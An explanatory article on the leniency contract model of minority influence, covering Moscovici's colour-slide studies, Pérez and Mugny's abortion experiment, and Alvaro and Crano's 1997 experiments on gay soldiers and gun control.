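# The leniency contract model of minority influence

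## What results did the model set out to explain?

The leniency contract is a social psychology model of how a few dissenters in a group affect the other members' opinions. William Crano and Eusebio Alvaro, both of Claremont Graduate University, developed it in the 1990s. They proposed that the majority lets dissenters speak and argues back very little, on the unspoken understanding that it will not have to change its mind. The majority's opinion on the disputed question then stays the same, but its opinions on related questions shift toward the dissenters' side. The model could apply to a student who disagrees with the prevailing politics on campus or a party member who opposes one of the party's policies, and perhaps to machine-learning researchers who warn that their own field may cause a catastrophe.

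Crano and Alvaro developed the model to try to explain results that other psychologists, most of them in Europe, had been reporting since the late 1960s. The usual accounts of persuasion could not easily explain these results.

### Minorities of opinion and minorities of identity

An attitude is a person's evaluation, for or against, of something such as a policy, a practice or a kind of music. Persuasion researchers usually measure attitudes with rating scales before and after people read or hear a message. The focal attitude is the one the message openly tries to change. A related attitude is one the message never mentions but which is connected to the focal attitude in the audience's mind, as views on contraception are connected to views on abortion.

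"Majority" and "minority" are harder to define. In *Dimensions of Majority and Minority Groups*, Seyranian, Atuel and Crano (2008) found several definitions in the literature. A minority may be small in number, low in power or status, or at odds with the prevailing norm. Experimenters mostly rely on number. They tell participants that, say, 18% of people hold a view, and then present that view. In this line of research, the minority is the people whose opinion most others reject, and the participants normally belong to the majority.

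An in-group is a group to which a person belongs, and an out-group is one to which the person does not. A minority can belong to either. If most students at a university favour some policy, a fellow student who opposes it belongs to an in-group minority, while someone from a rival university who opposes it belongs to an out-group minority.

Alvaro and Crano (2017), in *Reflections on Gabriel Mugny’s Contributions to Attitude-Centric Theory and Research*, complain that much of the early research used "minority" and "out-group" as synonyms. This makes it hard to tell why a speaker failed to persuade. If heterosexual listeners ignore a gay speaker who argues for gay rights, they may be resisting an unpopular opinion, or they may be discounting someone from another group. In the 1980s Anne Maass and Russell Clark began to separate minority opinion from group membership with their work on "double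 minorities", people who differ from the majority both in what they think and in a social characteristic such as ethnicity or sexual orientation.

### The blue slides

Research on influence in groups had long concentrated on the pressure that majorities put on minorities. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s, a participant sat among people who were secretly working for the experimenter and who all gave the same plainly wrong answer about what they saw. Many participants gave the same wrong answer. Serge Moscovici, a social psychologist in Paris, wanted to know how a minority could influence a majority, since new ideas in science and politics usually begin with a few people who have no authority.

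In 1969 Moscovici, Elisabeth Lage and Martine Naffrechoux reversed Asch's arrangement by placing two confederates in a group with four real participants. *Minority Influence* (Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues, 2016) describes the procedure. The six people first took a colour test, which established that everyone present had normal vision. They then looked at slides that were all blue and differed only in brightness. In one version the confederates called every slide green; in another they said green two thirds of the time and blue otherwise. A control group answered privately, with no confederates.

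When the two confederates never wavered, the real participants answered "green" 8.42% of the time, compared with 1.25% when the confederates wavered and 0.25% in the control group. The 8.42% rate was low, but its difference from the control group was statistically significant. The consistent confederates had this effect even though they were outnumbered and their claim was obviously false.

The more surprising result came afterwards, in what seemed to be an unrelated study of vision. Each participant named the colours of a series of disks that ran from blue to green. Those who had sat with the consistent confederates began to say "green" earlier in the series than the control group did. The shift was larger among participants who had never said "green" in the group, so the confederates had apparently influenced the private judgments of people who had not agreed with them publicly.

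Moscovici and Lage (1976), in *Studies in social influence III*, then compared minorities with majorities on the same task. When a consistent minority of two faced four other people, those four answered "green" 10.07% of the time, and when a unanimous, consistent majority of four faced two others, those two did so 40.16% of the time. On the later disk test, though, only the participants who had faced the consistent minority differed from the control group.

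### Compliance and conversion

Moscovici built his conversion theory around this contrast. He thought that any disagreement creates a conflict, which people resolve differently depending on who disagrees with them. A person who differs from a majority assumes that so many people are probably right, and worries about being the odd one out. They therefore focus on the others and what they are saying, and pay hardly any attention to the slide. They may agree aloud, but because they have not looked at the slide again, they still see it as before once they are alone, a pattern psychologists call compliance.

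People begin by assuming that a minority is wrong. If the minority sticks to its answer and seems sure of itself, they start to wonder what it might be seeing and check its claim against the object, a process Moscovici called validation. They don't agree openly, because that would make them deviants too. But the effort of trying to see what the minority sees changes how they later judge the object in private. This hidden change, called conversion, depends on consistency, because people have no reason to check the claim of a minority that wavers.

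Moscovici himself conceded that the disk test was weak support for so strong a claim. Participants who had heard "green" over and over might just have had the word ready. To rule this out, Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) used afterimages in *Studies in Social Influence V*. Someone who stares at a blue slide and then looks at a white screen briefly sees yellow-orange; after a green slide, the afterimage is red-purple. Each of 46 female students at the University of Paris watched blue slides with one confederate, who always said "green". The experimenter told some of the students that 81.8% of earlier participants had agreed with the confederate, and others that only 18.2% had. A control group received no figures and heard no answers from the confederate.

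Hardly anyone said "green", but after the confederate left the room, students who believed she spoke for a minority reported afterimages closer to red-purple than they had at the start. Their average on a standardized scale rose from −0.20 to 0.34, while the average among students who thought she spoke for a majority fell from 0.20 to −0.18. Each group had 18 students, and their starting averages were well apart, which is a reason for caution. Moscovici and Personnaz called the phenomenon "more suggestive than it is firmly established", and later replications did not confirm the difference between minorities and majorities.

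Even a solid result with coloured slides would not have shown whether a similar conversion occurs in politics or morals. Alvaro and Crano remark that such slides are far removed from segregation or ethnic cleansing, the sort of issue on which minorities actually need to win people over. People can also name a colour without considering anyone's reasons. Researchers therefore had to give people arguments and measure their attitudes.

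### Change that comes late, and change somewhere else

Research on minority influence found two results that the standard theory of persuasion did not predict. That theory grew out of work by Carl Hovland and others in the 1950s, and dealt with credible or powerful speakers addressing a receptive audience. Researchers measured whether the audience's opinion changed on the topic of the message, usually straight away. On this view, if an unpopular speaker doesn't change the audience's opinion, the message has failed and there is nothing more to measure.

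The first surprise was delayed focal change, in which the focal attitude does not move when people read the minority's message but does move days or weeks later. *The social psychology of minority influence* (Mugny and Pérez, 1991) describes an experiment on abortion that Moscovici ran with Gabriel Mugny of the University of Geneva and Juan Antonio Pérez of the University of Valencia. Before reading a minority's case for legal abortion, some participants had to pick out four of the minority's demands as unreasonable and not worth considering. Right after reading, these participants were less favourable to abortion than others who had not had to dismiss anything. Three weeks later they had become more favourable to both abortion and contraception, so having to reject the arguments had only delayed their effect.

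The other surprise was indirect change, in which people keep their attitude on the issue the minority raised but change one on a related issue it never mentioned.

Alvaro and Crano say that both results appeared "irregularly" in the early research, although a 1994 meta-analysis found that minorities generally have more effect on private and indirect measures than on open ones. It is also uncertain whether only minorities have these effects. Researchers who studied majorities tended to measure one attitude at a time, so they would have missed any indirect change.

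Researchers also meant quite different things by "indirect" influence. Moscovici and Personnaz measured the colour of an afterimage. Aebischer, Hewstone and Henderson's *Minority influence and musical preference* (1984) found that after hearing that a minority preferred hard rock, people became more accepting of contemporary music, which is similar in spirit but was not what the minority had endorsed. Charlan Nemeth, another early researcher in the field, was interested in creativity. In a 1983 experiment she ran with Joel Wachtler, participants had to find a standard figure hidden inside more complicated ones. They tended to copy a majority's answers, but a minority's answers led them to find other correct solutions that nobody had pointed out, even when the minority was wrong.

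These findings are similar, but they may have different causes. Someone who solves a puzzle in a new way has not moved closer to the minority's opinion, and an afterimage is not an opinion. Mugny and Pérez defined indirect influence more narrowly, as a change of position on issues that the minority's message did not address, and Crano and Alvaro later adopted this definition.

### The abortion and contraception experiment

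*Paradoxical effects of categorization in minority influence* (Pérez and Mugny, 1987) did most to establish this meaning, and Crano and Alvaro credit it with helping to inspire their model. The participants were 165 Spanish schoolgirls aged 15 to 18, most of whom opposed abortion, as did most people in Spain at the time. The researchers first measured the girls' attitudes, then had them read a strongly worded text in favour of voluntary abortion. Half were told that a minority of women had written it, and half that a minority of men had. Since all the readers were girls, the women counted as the in-group and the men as the out-group.

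The girls then saw five of the text's claims again. Some girls were told that a majority of women opposed these claims, and others that a majority of men did. Crossing the two factors gave four versions of the experiment. Afterwards Pérez and Mugny measured the girls' attitudes to abortion, the focal issue, and to contraception, which the text had not mentioned.

Alvaro and Crano summarize the outcome in a way that fits their model well. The female minority had no clear effect on views about abortion, but girls who read its message became more liberal about contraception, while the male minority had little influence on either. The original investigators tell a more complicated story. This is the pattern across the four versions, as Mugny and Pérez describe it:

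| Who wrote the message | Who opposed it | Influence on abortion views | Influence on contraception views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female minority | Female majority | None | None |
| Female minority | Male majority | Weaker | Strongest |
| Male minority | Female majority | Weaker | Some |
| Male minority | Male majority | Strongest | None |

Both accounts place the largest shift on contraception among girls who read a message from their own sex, but they explain it differently. In the table, views on contraception shift when the minority and its opponents are of different sexes, but not when both are male or both are female. Pérez and Mugny concluded that a visible group difference helped the girls recognize the minority's position as distinct and valid, even while they discriminated against it. Men were the most persuasive on abortion itself, hence the paper's subtitle, "When being an outgroup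 is an advantage".

The difference is awkward for the leniency contract. Crano and Alvaro hold that the majority always defines the in-group, so a male majority facing female readers does not fit their model, and they admit that this makes a formal comparison difficult. But the results without the two male-majority versions contradict their prediction. With women as the opponents, the male minority changed views on contraception somewhat, while the female minority did not change them at all. Mugny and Pérez report a similar result from an earlier experiment. Young women who read a pro-abortion text from an unspecified minority changed their views only on contraception. When the text was explicitly attributed to women, they changed their views on neither issue and described the minority as rigid, extremist and self-interested. The 1987 study is therefore better evidence that indirect change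 can happen than that in-group minorities cause it.

Sex was also a poor choice of group for settling that point. Abortion affects women and men differently, so a reader may see a woman's case for it as self-interested and a man's as impartial, regardless of any loyalty to her own group. Status is another possible explanation, since Mugny and Pérez themselves suggest that the young women in the earlier experiment may have deferred to the men because they saw them as socially superior. Because no boys took part, the experiment could not separate the effect of an in-group source from that of a female source. The design also lacked a version in which a majority supported abortion, so the results cannot show that the source's minority status mattered.

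The choice of issues creates another ambiguity. Abortion and contraception are so plainly connected that a girl could have worked out what the authors would say about contraception and decided that she agreed with them that far. Mugny took roughly this view, and thought that readers grasped a principle of tolerance behind the message. Crano and Alvaro suspected that no such reasoning was necessary, and that a reader's attitude might shift without her noticing any link to what she had just read. They then had to explain what else could make people reject a view and still shift their attitude on a related issue.

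## What is the leniency contract, and how does it lead to indirect change?

In Crano and Alvaro's account, a group can't expel every member who disagrees or change its mind each time one complains. The leniency contract is a compromise in which the majority listens politely to the dissenters but keeps its view. Crano and Alvaro believe that every established group has such a contract, because it eases the dissenters' grievances and keeps the group stable.

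Suppose nearly all the members of a cycling club oppose a law that would make helmets compulsory, and a few members write a piece for the club newsletter supporting it. Another member reads the piece politely to the end and still opposes the law, but now has a slightly better opinion of speed cameras, which the piece never mentioned. This is displacement, in which a related attitude changes but the focal attitude, here towards the helmet law, does not. Crano and Alvaro expect displacement straight after a lenient hearing. If the reader had come to support the helmet law and then speed cameras as well, the change would be generalization, which is much less puzzling.

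The theory is mostly about the majority, although the word "contract" suggests two parties. Jung and Bramson, in *A Recipe for Social Change*, do give the minority a role, which is to accept that the majority probably won't change its view on the disputed point. But someone reading a printed message in a psychology laboratory has no dissenters to bargain with, and can at most be following a habit learned in real groups. Alvaro and Crano call the agreement "unconscious" in one place and "mutually recognized" in another. It is safer to think of it as a habit, since the mechanism needs only the majority's restraint and would work just as well if the dissenters expected to win.

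### How a lenient hearing moves a related attitude

The process begins with surprise. The reader expects other cyclists to agree about helmets, so they pay attention to a piece by fellow members who disagree.

After noticing the disagreement, the reader could defend the old view by derogation (thinking less of the authors because of what they wrote) or by counterarguing (coming up with objections while reading). Doing either to a fellow member is unpleasant and might harm the club. Alvaro and Crano mention group harmony, courtesy and curiosity as motives for hearing a fellow member out, and suggest that the attitude is one of "live and let live". The reader would have less reason to be gentle with a motorists' association that made the same case.

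But the reader doesn't agree with the authors either. People rarely give up views that matter to their group because a few members ask them to. According to Butera and colleagues, they are also reluctant to be identified with a minority, even one from their own group.

This leaves the reader with a set of arguments and few objections to them. Crano and Alvaro hold that the arguments then enter the attitude network, an assumed web of links through which a change in one attitude can affect others. The arguments put pressure on the network, and since the reader won't change their attitude to helmets, their attitude to something connected with helmets changes instead.

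Researchers can check several of these steps separately. Lenient readers should list few objections when asked for their thoughts, and should rate the authors about as favourably as they otherwise would. They should also remember the message, since its content could not enter the network otherwise. Crano and Alvaro's experiments, published in 1996 and 1997, looked for signs like these.

Mugny, like Moscovici, had put conflict at the centre of his theory. Alvaro and Crano accept that people feel conflict whenever they hear something they disagree with, but in their view people take in the message because of leniency.

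### Accepting first and rejecting later

People don't necessarily believe an argument just because they haven't countered it. To explain why such an argument should have any effect, Alvaro and Crano borrow an idea from the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who in 1991 contrasted two old views of belief. In the first, which Gilbert traced to René Descartes, people judge whether a statement is true as they take it in. In the second, which he traced to Baruch Spinoza, people accept a statement as true in the act of understanding it. They may reject it afterwards, but that is a separate step that takes effort.

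The two views make different predictions about a reader who is interrupted before checking a statement. The reader should have no belief either way if people check statements before believing them, but should believe the statement if people believe first. Alvaro and Crano side with Spinoza. They place Mugny nearer to Descartes, and note that he is fond of a maxim by the French philosopher Émile-Auguste Chartier, "To think is to say no."

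In the cycling club, a reader who takes in the claim that a helmet law would save lives briefly accepts it. Finding flaws in the claim would take some work and would feel like picking a fight with friends, so the reader politely leaves it alone and does not go on to reject it.

However, being too polite to object differs somewhat from being unable to. In Gilbert's account, rejecting a statement uses up mental resources, so the account applies most obviously to people who are tired, hurried or distracted. The club member has the time and energy to object but isn't inclined to. The effect may be the same in both cases, but that is an extra assumption, and evidence that distracted people believe false statements would not establish it.

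The model makes indirect change depend on strong arguments, but it is hard to see why. If people accept whatever they understand, and leniency stops them from then rejecting it, they should accept weak arguments too. Gardikiotis, Prodromitis and Papastamou, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book that includes one of Crano's later accounts, describe an audience that thinks about the minority's message in depth and responds to the quality of its arguments, whereas Alvaro and Crano call the lenient way of reading "uncritical".

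Perhaps people can follow an argument closely enough to recognize its strength without looking for its flaws, as they might when listening to a friend's side of a quarrel. The model depends on readers doing roughly this, because careless readers would not notice an argument's strength and critical readers would start to refute it.

### Links that the reader may not notice

Crano and Alvaro also draw on spreading activation, a theory of memory that Allan Collins and Elizabeth Loftus proposed in 1975. In this theory, concepts are nodes in a network, joined by paths of varying strength. Thinking of a concept activates its node, and some of the activation travels along the paths to neighbouring nodes. Someone who has just heard the word "bread" is therefore quicker to think of "butter". Alvaro and Crano suppose that attitudes form a similar network, so reading about the helmet law activates the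 reader's attitude to it and, more weakly, the attitudes connected with it.

The reader doesn't have to know about the connection. Helmet laws and speed cameras both use the law to make people safer whether they like it or not, and a person who has complained about such measures for years may feel similarly about the two without ever having compared them. Alvaro and Crano think such links operate automatically, both when people form the network and when they use it. Paying attention to a message is enough to start the process, and people can't control it.

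Mugny thought that readers had to grasp a principle behind the message, so the two theories make different predictions about issues whose connection people can't see. On Mugny's view, a message about one issue should not change attitudes toward the other. If the network works automatically, those attitudes may change anyway. Crano and Alvaro therefore looked for issues that participants considered unrelated, such as gay soldiers and gun control in their 1997 experiment.

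For the model to work, the links between attitudes have to carry approval and disapproval as well as attention. Activating an attitude doesn't necessarily change it, just as hearing "bread" brings butter to mind but doesn't make anyone like butter more. Dickel (2012) states this assumption explicitly in *Attitudes in Context*, a dissertation on minority and majority influence. In a chapter written with four colleagues, Dickel proposes that when people learn something about an object, they automatically evaluate it, and the evaluation then spreads to whatever they associate with the object.

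Dickel also explains in more detail than Crano and Alvaro which links should matter. Stronger associations should produce larger shifts, but the influence need not be equal in both directions. Suppose a person's attitudes to homeless people and to immigrants are connected only because both depend on a general belief that some groups deserve to rank above others. A message that weakened this belief should then affect the person's attitude to immigrants more than a message about homeless people would.

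Dickel also expects negative evaluations to spread more easily than positive ones. A computer game that Russell Fazio and colleagues used in 2004 provides some support. Players learned which beans were good or bad, then judged new beans that differed in shape and number of spots. They were more inclined to reject a bean that resembled a bad one than to accept one that resembled a good one. The game didn't involve minorities or arguments, so it shows only that evaluations can spread unevenly between similar things.

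### One theory under several names

The leniency contract goes by several names, partly because it belongs to a larger theory. Crano and Alvaro used the word "leniency" in the subtitle of their 1997 paper. In 1998 they presented the context/comparison model, which covers influence by both majorities and minorities. Crano returned to minority influence in a 2001 chapter, *Social Influence, Social Identity, and Ingroup Leniency*. In 2009 Crano and Viviane Seyranian combined the two labels in the subtitle of *How Minorities Prevail*, which refers to "the context/comparison-leniency contract model".

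Jung and Bramson instead use the name "context/categorization–leniency contract theory" and cite Crano's 2001 and 2010 publications. Butera and colleagues keep the 1998 name for the whole theory and cite the 2010 publication for the tacit contract. The treatment of in-group minorities is much the same under all these names, so readers need not treat them as separate theories.

In the model's account of majority influence, as Gardikiotis and colleagues summarize it, people who receive a message from a majority first consider whether they belong to the same group. They then consider whether the majority knows enough about the subject and has the standing to speak on it, and whether the subject affects them personally. If the answer to each question is yes, they think hard about the message, and strong arguments tend to change their minds on the issue itself. They have no need to resist, because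 agreeing with most of one's own group carries no stigma.

If the majority of a cycling club persuades a member about helmets, the member's attitude to speed cameras should shift too, because the two attitudes are linked. Evidence that a minority's message changed a related attitude is therefore not enough to support the leniency contract, since any persuasive message might do that. The model's distinctive prediction is that the related attitude will change while the focal one does not.

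### When should indirect change occur?

Crano and Alvaro expect only some in-group minorities to get a lenient hearing, and only some hearings to have an effect. The table lists the main conditions, and each row assumes that the other conditions are favourable. People have a vested attitude when they have something personal at stake, as a daily cyclist does in the helmet law.

| Condition | Setting | Predicted result of a minority's message |
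|---|---|---|
| Source | In-group | Lenient hearing, then indirect change with no immediate focal change |
| Source | Out-group | Derogation and little or no change, with exceptions for questions of fact and for out-groups that people think well of |
| Arguments | Strong | Indirect change |
| Arguments | Weak | Little or no change, even after a lenient hearing |
| Kind of question | Taste or opinion | Indirect change from an in-group minority, while people dismiss an out-group |
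| Kind of question | Fact | More interest in what an out-group has to say, and possibly more influence for it than for an in-group |
| Audience's attitude | Weak | Little resistance, so a minority that stands out gets attention and careful thought |
| Audience's attitude | Vested | Resistance on the focal issue, so change appears only on related ones |
| Threat to the group's existence | Absent | Leniency |
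| Threat to the group's existence | Present | No leniency, and so no indirect change |

The threat condition concerns whether a disagreement endangers the group's survival, not how strongly members feel about the issue. Cyclists may care a great deal about helmet laws, but their club can survive a disagreement over them. If the dissenters had written that cycling on roads is too dangerous for anyone, they would have challenged the club's reason for existing, and other members would be unlikely to let that pass out of politeness.

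The in-group's usual advantage can reverse when the question is one of fact rather than opinion. Whether the law should force people to wear helmets is largely a question of values, and cyclists expect motorists to see it differently. Alvaro and Crano suggest that people feel no need to settle such differences with outsiders and may even like having them. But whether helmets prevent head injuries is a question of fact, and cyclists who dislike the law may all hope that the answer is no. Another cyclist's opinion is therefore a weak check, and a count of injuries by the local walking club, which has no such hope, could be more informative.

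An out-group that wants this advantage has to keep the question factual. Alvaro and Crano warn that the majority may try to turn it back into a matter of opinion, as the cyclists would if they replied that the real issue was freedom. The advantage is more a proposal than an established finding, since most experiments on minority influence and attitudes have dealt with matters of taste or opinion. Butera and colleagues mention another exception to the general rejection of out-groups. An out-group that people view favourably or neutrally may have some delayed effect if its message is strong.

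The model also applies only to people who already disagree with the message. Someone who has never thought about helmet laws has no position to defend, and Alvaro and Crano say the usual rules don't hold when people form an attitude for the first time.

The model's five conditions make it difficult to refute. With two settings each, they give 32 combinations, and the published accounts make definite predictions for only some of them. If an in-group minority has no effect, a defender of the model can reply that the minority's arguments were weak or that it threatened the group. That reply is fair only if somebody measured argument strength and threat independently, preferably before the experiment. The kind of question also has to be established independently, since people can disagree about whether something is a matter of fact.

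### An illustration with numbers

The published model is verbal, and Crano and Alvaro give no equation for it. The following formula and all the numbers in it are purely illustrative, but they help to show how the parts fit together:

shift in the related attitude = pull of the message × share left unrefuted × strength of the link

The pull is how many points the message would move a reader who accepted all of it, on a nine-point scale. The share left unrefuted is 0 if the reader rejects every argument and 1 if the reader rejects none. The strength of the link runs from 0 for unconnected attitudes to 1 for attitudes that always move together. Suppose the newsletter piece has a pull of 2 points, a lenient reader leaves 80% of it unrefuted, and the link between helmet laws and speed cameras has a strength of 0.5. The reader's support for speed cameras then rises by 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8 points.

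| Source and arguments | Related issue | Pull | Share unrefuted | Link | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellow members, strong | Speed cameras | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| Motorists' association, strong | Speed cameras | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Fellow members, weak | Speed cameras | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Fellow members, strong | Library opening hours | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.16 |

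The motorists make the same case as the fellow members but have a quarter of the effect, because the reader argues against it. The numbers are multiplied because the verbal model requires every condition to be met. If the reader refutes the whole message, or the two issues are unrelated, there is no indirect change, however strong the other factors are. Adding the numbers would wrongly predict change from a fully refuted message when the two issues were strongly linked.

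The table also shows why a small shift is hard to interpret. Good arguments from outsiders and poor arguments from insiders both produce a shift of 0.2 points, so a researcher who measured only the related attitude could not tell which had caused it. Counting the reader's objections would help distinguish the two cases.

Small shifts are hard to detect as well. If answers on the nine-point scale have a standard deviation of 2, an experiment needs roughly 100 people who read the message and 100 who don't to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.8 points. For a shift of 0.2 points it needs about 1,600 in each group.

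Jung and Bramson did turn the theory into a computer simulation, but they used simple rules instead of a formula like this one. Each of the 1,600 simulated people has two related attitudes, each with two possible values, and treats eight neighbours as the in-group. At every step, each person compares one attitude with that of a randomly chosen neighbour. If the two differ and most of the neighbours share the other person's view, the first person adopts it. If only a minority share it, the first person keeps the disputed attitude and changes the related one, provided that the other person's two attitudes are consistent with each other. The simulation has no strong or weak arguments and no degrees of leniency. Because it assumes displacement, it can help researchers study the effects of displacement in a large population, but it can't explain why displacement happens.

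### Why the related attitude and not the focal one?

The illustrative formula has the problem of predicting more change on the helmet law than on speed cameras. Because the message is about the law, nothing weakens its effect on that attitude, so the lenient reader's attitude to the law should rise by 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 points, twice as much as the attitude to speed cameras. To get displacement, one has to add something that blocks change on the law but leaves the other attitude free to change.

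Crano and Alvaro argue that the reader is determined not to give way on the law. The contract covers only that question. Neither side has mentioned speed cameras, so the reader has no reason to be on guard about them, and a change of mind there wouldn't look like siding with the dissenters. Alvaro and Crano say the message puts pressure on the reader's attitudes, which then change on related issues. They add that a large enough shift may unsettle the network of connected attitudes and eventually change the reader's attitude to the law too.

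This explains why a reader would want to hold firm on the helmet law, but not how the arguments can change related attitudes without changing that one. If the message affects the attitude to speed cameras through the attitude to the helmet law, one would expect the attitude to the law to change first. Perhaps it does, and the reader then suppresses the change or doesn't admit to it. Or perhaps the focal attitude stays the same, and the arguments affect related attitudes by some other route. An explanation based on pressure is consistent with both possibilities.

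Dickel's account comes closer to the idea of a suppressed change. The reader's immediate reaction to the helmet law does become more favourable, and this change spreads to speed cameras. The reader then thinks about the law and rejects the new reaction, but doesn't think to do the same for speed cameras. If this is right, questionnaires should show change only on the related issue. Measures based on how quickly people sort words or pictures leave them less time to correct themselves, so these should show change on both issues. If even the quick measures found no change on the focal issue, that would count against the idea of a suppressed reaction.

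The account also implies that indirect change is more likely when people don't notice the link between the two issues. Dickel expects displacement to be greatest when the issues are moderately similar. If they have too little in common, influence doesn't spread from one to the other, and if they are obviously alike, the reader resists influence on both. The abortion and contraception experiment doesn't fit this easily, because the connection was plain and views on contraception still changed in some versions. But without a scale of similarity, it is hard to say whether these issues should count as too similar.

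Dickel offers another explanation that doesn't require any hidden change. Suppose a leaflet in favour of car-sharing persuades someone to give more weight to the environment. They still don't want to share a car, because they dislike the idea of sharing one with strangers. That objection doesn't apply to cycling, so they become slightly keener on it.

This explanation is easier to understand than pressure in a network, but leniency plays a much smaller part in it. The reader of the leaflet argues against car-sharing but still changes their mind about bicycles, and would presumably do so whoever wrote it. If most displacement works this way, an out-group could produce it as effectively as an in-group, as long as people's objections applied only to the focal issue. To show that leniency matters, experimenters have to find more indirect change after an in-group minority's message than after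 the same message from an out-group, and fewer objections among the people who changed.

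## What did the experiments on gay soldiers and gun control find?

Alvaro and Crano looked for both signs in experiments they published in 1997. They used two American political issues, gun control and whether gay people should serve in the armed forces. At the time, gay Americans could serve only if they kept their sexuality secret. Alvaro and Crano expected most of the student participants to hold progressive views, so only a minority of their fellow students would be likely to argue for keeping gay people out of the forces.

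### What readers do with a dissenter's message

The year before, Alvaro and Crano had compared people's reactions to the same message when it came from a majority, an in-group minority or an out-group minority (*Cognitive Responses to Minority- or Majority-Based Communications*, 1996). They looked at whether readers approved of the message and its source, what they remembered, and how much they elaborated on the message, meaning how much they thought about its content, for instance by connecting it with things they already knew. Readers elaborated on the message and recalled it more when they believed it came from an in-group minority.

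Good recall suggests that readers who raised few objections were still paying attention. But people also remember arguments that annoyed them and that they spent time refuting, so support for the model requires both good recall and few objections.

*Attitude change*, Wood's (2000) review of persuasion research, explains why such readers should be rare. People don't usually look to a minority for guidance, so they have little reason to study its message. If they do study it, they tend to be biased against it because so few others agree. Wood thought that Crano and colleagues had shown, in "a series of elegant experiments", how an in-group minority could get past both obstacles.

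### Finding two issues that seem unrelated

Abortion and contraception were too obviously connected to test whether influence can spread from one attitude to another without the reader noticing. *Indirect Minority Influence* (Alvaro and Crano, 1997) began with a preliminary study of 408 people that used multidimensional scaling to find which attitudes were related.

Multidimensional scaling turns a list of distances into a map. For example, it can use the distances between pairs of cities to work out where the cities lie relative to each other. It can also map issues, using scores for how different each pair seems to people. Suppose the scores are 3 for gay soldiers and gun control, 4 for gay soldiers and tuition fees, and 5 for gun control and tuition fees. A right-angled triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5 fits these invented scores exactly, so the three issues go at its corners, with gay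 soldiers at the right angle.

An exact fit is usually impossible with more issues. If four issues all differ from each other by 1, three of them form an equilateral triangle, and no point on the page is at a distance of 1 from all three corners. The computer then looks for the arrangement with the least mismatch, which statisticians call stress. A common formula is:

stress = √(sum of (map distance − score)² ÷ sum of (map distance)²)

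If the four issues go at the corners of a square with sides of 1, the sides match the scores, but the diagonals are 1.41 instead of 1. The stress is then about 0.21, where 0 is a perfect fit. Adding a third dimension would remove the mismatch, but researchers find maps with many dimensions hard to interpret.

Later researchers disagree about where Alvaro and Crano's scores came from. For a dissertation on climate change messages, *Lateral Attitude Change on Environmental Issues*, Cruz (2016) asked 24 students how likely it was that changing their mind on one issue would lead them to change it on another. The eleven issues produced 110 questions because Cruz asked about each pair in both directions: a change of mind about guns might affect someone's view of vaccination more than the reverse. Cruz modelled this task on the 1997 paper and used the answers to map the issues.

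Bohner, Linne and colleagues (2020), in *Lateral Attitude Change*, describe the map and the students' estimates as two separate tests. In their own work, they drew the map from ratings of each issue on four scales with opposite adjectives at the ends, and used the estimates to check whether people were aware of a link. This account fits the 1997 result better, because Alvaro and Crano reported that some attitudes were correlated and close together on the map although participants did not realize they were related. If the map had come from participants' own estimates, issues they thought unrelated would probably have been far apart.

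Gay soldiers and gun control were one of these pairs, but that doesn't prove the two attitudes are linked in any one person's mind. Both the correlation and the map describe the group as a whole, and in a sample of 408, a correlation of only 0.1 is statistically significant. If conservatives tend to oppose gay soldiers and gun control, and liberals tend to favour both, the attitudes will be correlated even if nobody's view of one has affected their view of the other. They may also be correlated only because both depend on the same underlying value, a possibility Cruz raises.

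Participants may also have seen a link between the two issues. Alvaro and Crano asked them whether they would change their attitude on one issue if they had changed it on the other. A student could know that the same politicians oppose gay soldiers and gun control and still answer no. People may also dislike admitting that their opinion on one subject depends on their opinion on another. Bohner and colleagues reworded the question to ask about "someone" for this sort of reason. Even then, they could not find a topic that was close to their main one on the map but that people thought really unlikely to change with it. Hidden links of the kind Alvaro and Crano wanted may be rare, or hard to find with these methods.

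### Study 1: a message against gay soldiers

In the first experiment, 222 participants read a message in favour of banning gay soldiers. Alvaro and Crano attributed the message to a majority, an in-group minority or an out-group minority. The in-group was the participants' fellow students.

Attitudes to gay soldiers did not change noticeably, whoever the source was. But participants who believed that the message came from a minority of their fellow students became less favourable to gun control, which the message did not mention. They also rated the source more favourably and argued less strongly against the message than participants in the other groups. Both differences were statistically significant at the 5% level.

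This was a much better test than Pérez and Mugny's abortion experiment, which had no version with a majority in favour of abortion. Here a majority and an in-group minority gave the same message, so comparing them shows whether it matters that few people hold the view. Comparing the in-group and out-group minorities shows whether it matters that the speakers belong to the reader's group. Gun control attitudes shifted only when the source was an in-group minority, as the leniency contract predicts.

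Participants became less favourable to gun control, moving towards the position that American conservatives usually hold. This suggests that a political association connected the two attitudes. A ban on gay soldiers and gun control both restrict what people may do, so readers who had taken from the message a general principle that the state may restrict individuals for the common good should have become more favourable to gun control. A defender of Mugny's theory could reply, however, that readers had recognized a conservative outlook behind the message and moved towards it.

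The result for the majority is harder to explain. According to the model, an in-group majority should change readers' attitudes on the issue itself if the issue matters to them. The majority in Study 1 didn't change participants' attitudes, and participants rated the majority less favourably than the in-group minority. Perhaps the issue of gay soldiers did not matter enough to most students for the majority's view to influence them.

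Participants may also have disbelieved what they were told about the majority. If most students on a progressive campus accept gay soldiers, participants could tell by thinking of their friends that most students did not want a ban. The claim that a minority wanted one was true, or at least easy to believe. The in-group minority may therefore have had more influence than the majority partly because the claim about it was more plausible. This would not explain the difference between the in-group and out-group minorities, however, since it is also easy to believe that some outsiders want a ban.

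The model predicts leniency only if the message doesn't threaten the group, so it also matters whether this message did. In their 2017 account, Alvaro and Crano say that the university's reputation for progressive thought was a valuable part of a student's identity. They assumed that the issue of gay soldiers was not central to that identity, so students would hear the dissenters out. One could just as easily have argued beforehand that an attack on gay rights threatened the campus's progressive identity and would anger students. The participants' mild reaction fits Alvaro and Crano's assumption, but if it is used as evidence that there was no threat, it can't also confirm the prediction that students would be lenient because there was no threat.

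### Study 2: the issues change places

The results of Study 1 might only show that opinions on gun control are easier to change than opinions on gay soldiers, perhaps because students had firm views about gay people and vaguer ones about guns. Alvaro and Crano therefore reversed the issues for another 78 participants, so that the message was about gun control and gay soldiers became the related issue. As in Study 1, the in-group minority changed attitudes to the related issue, gay soldiers, but not to gun control.

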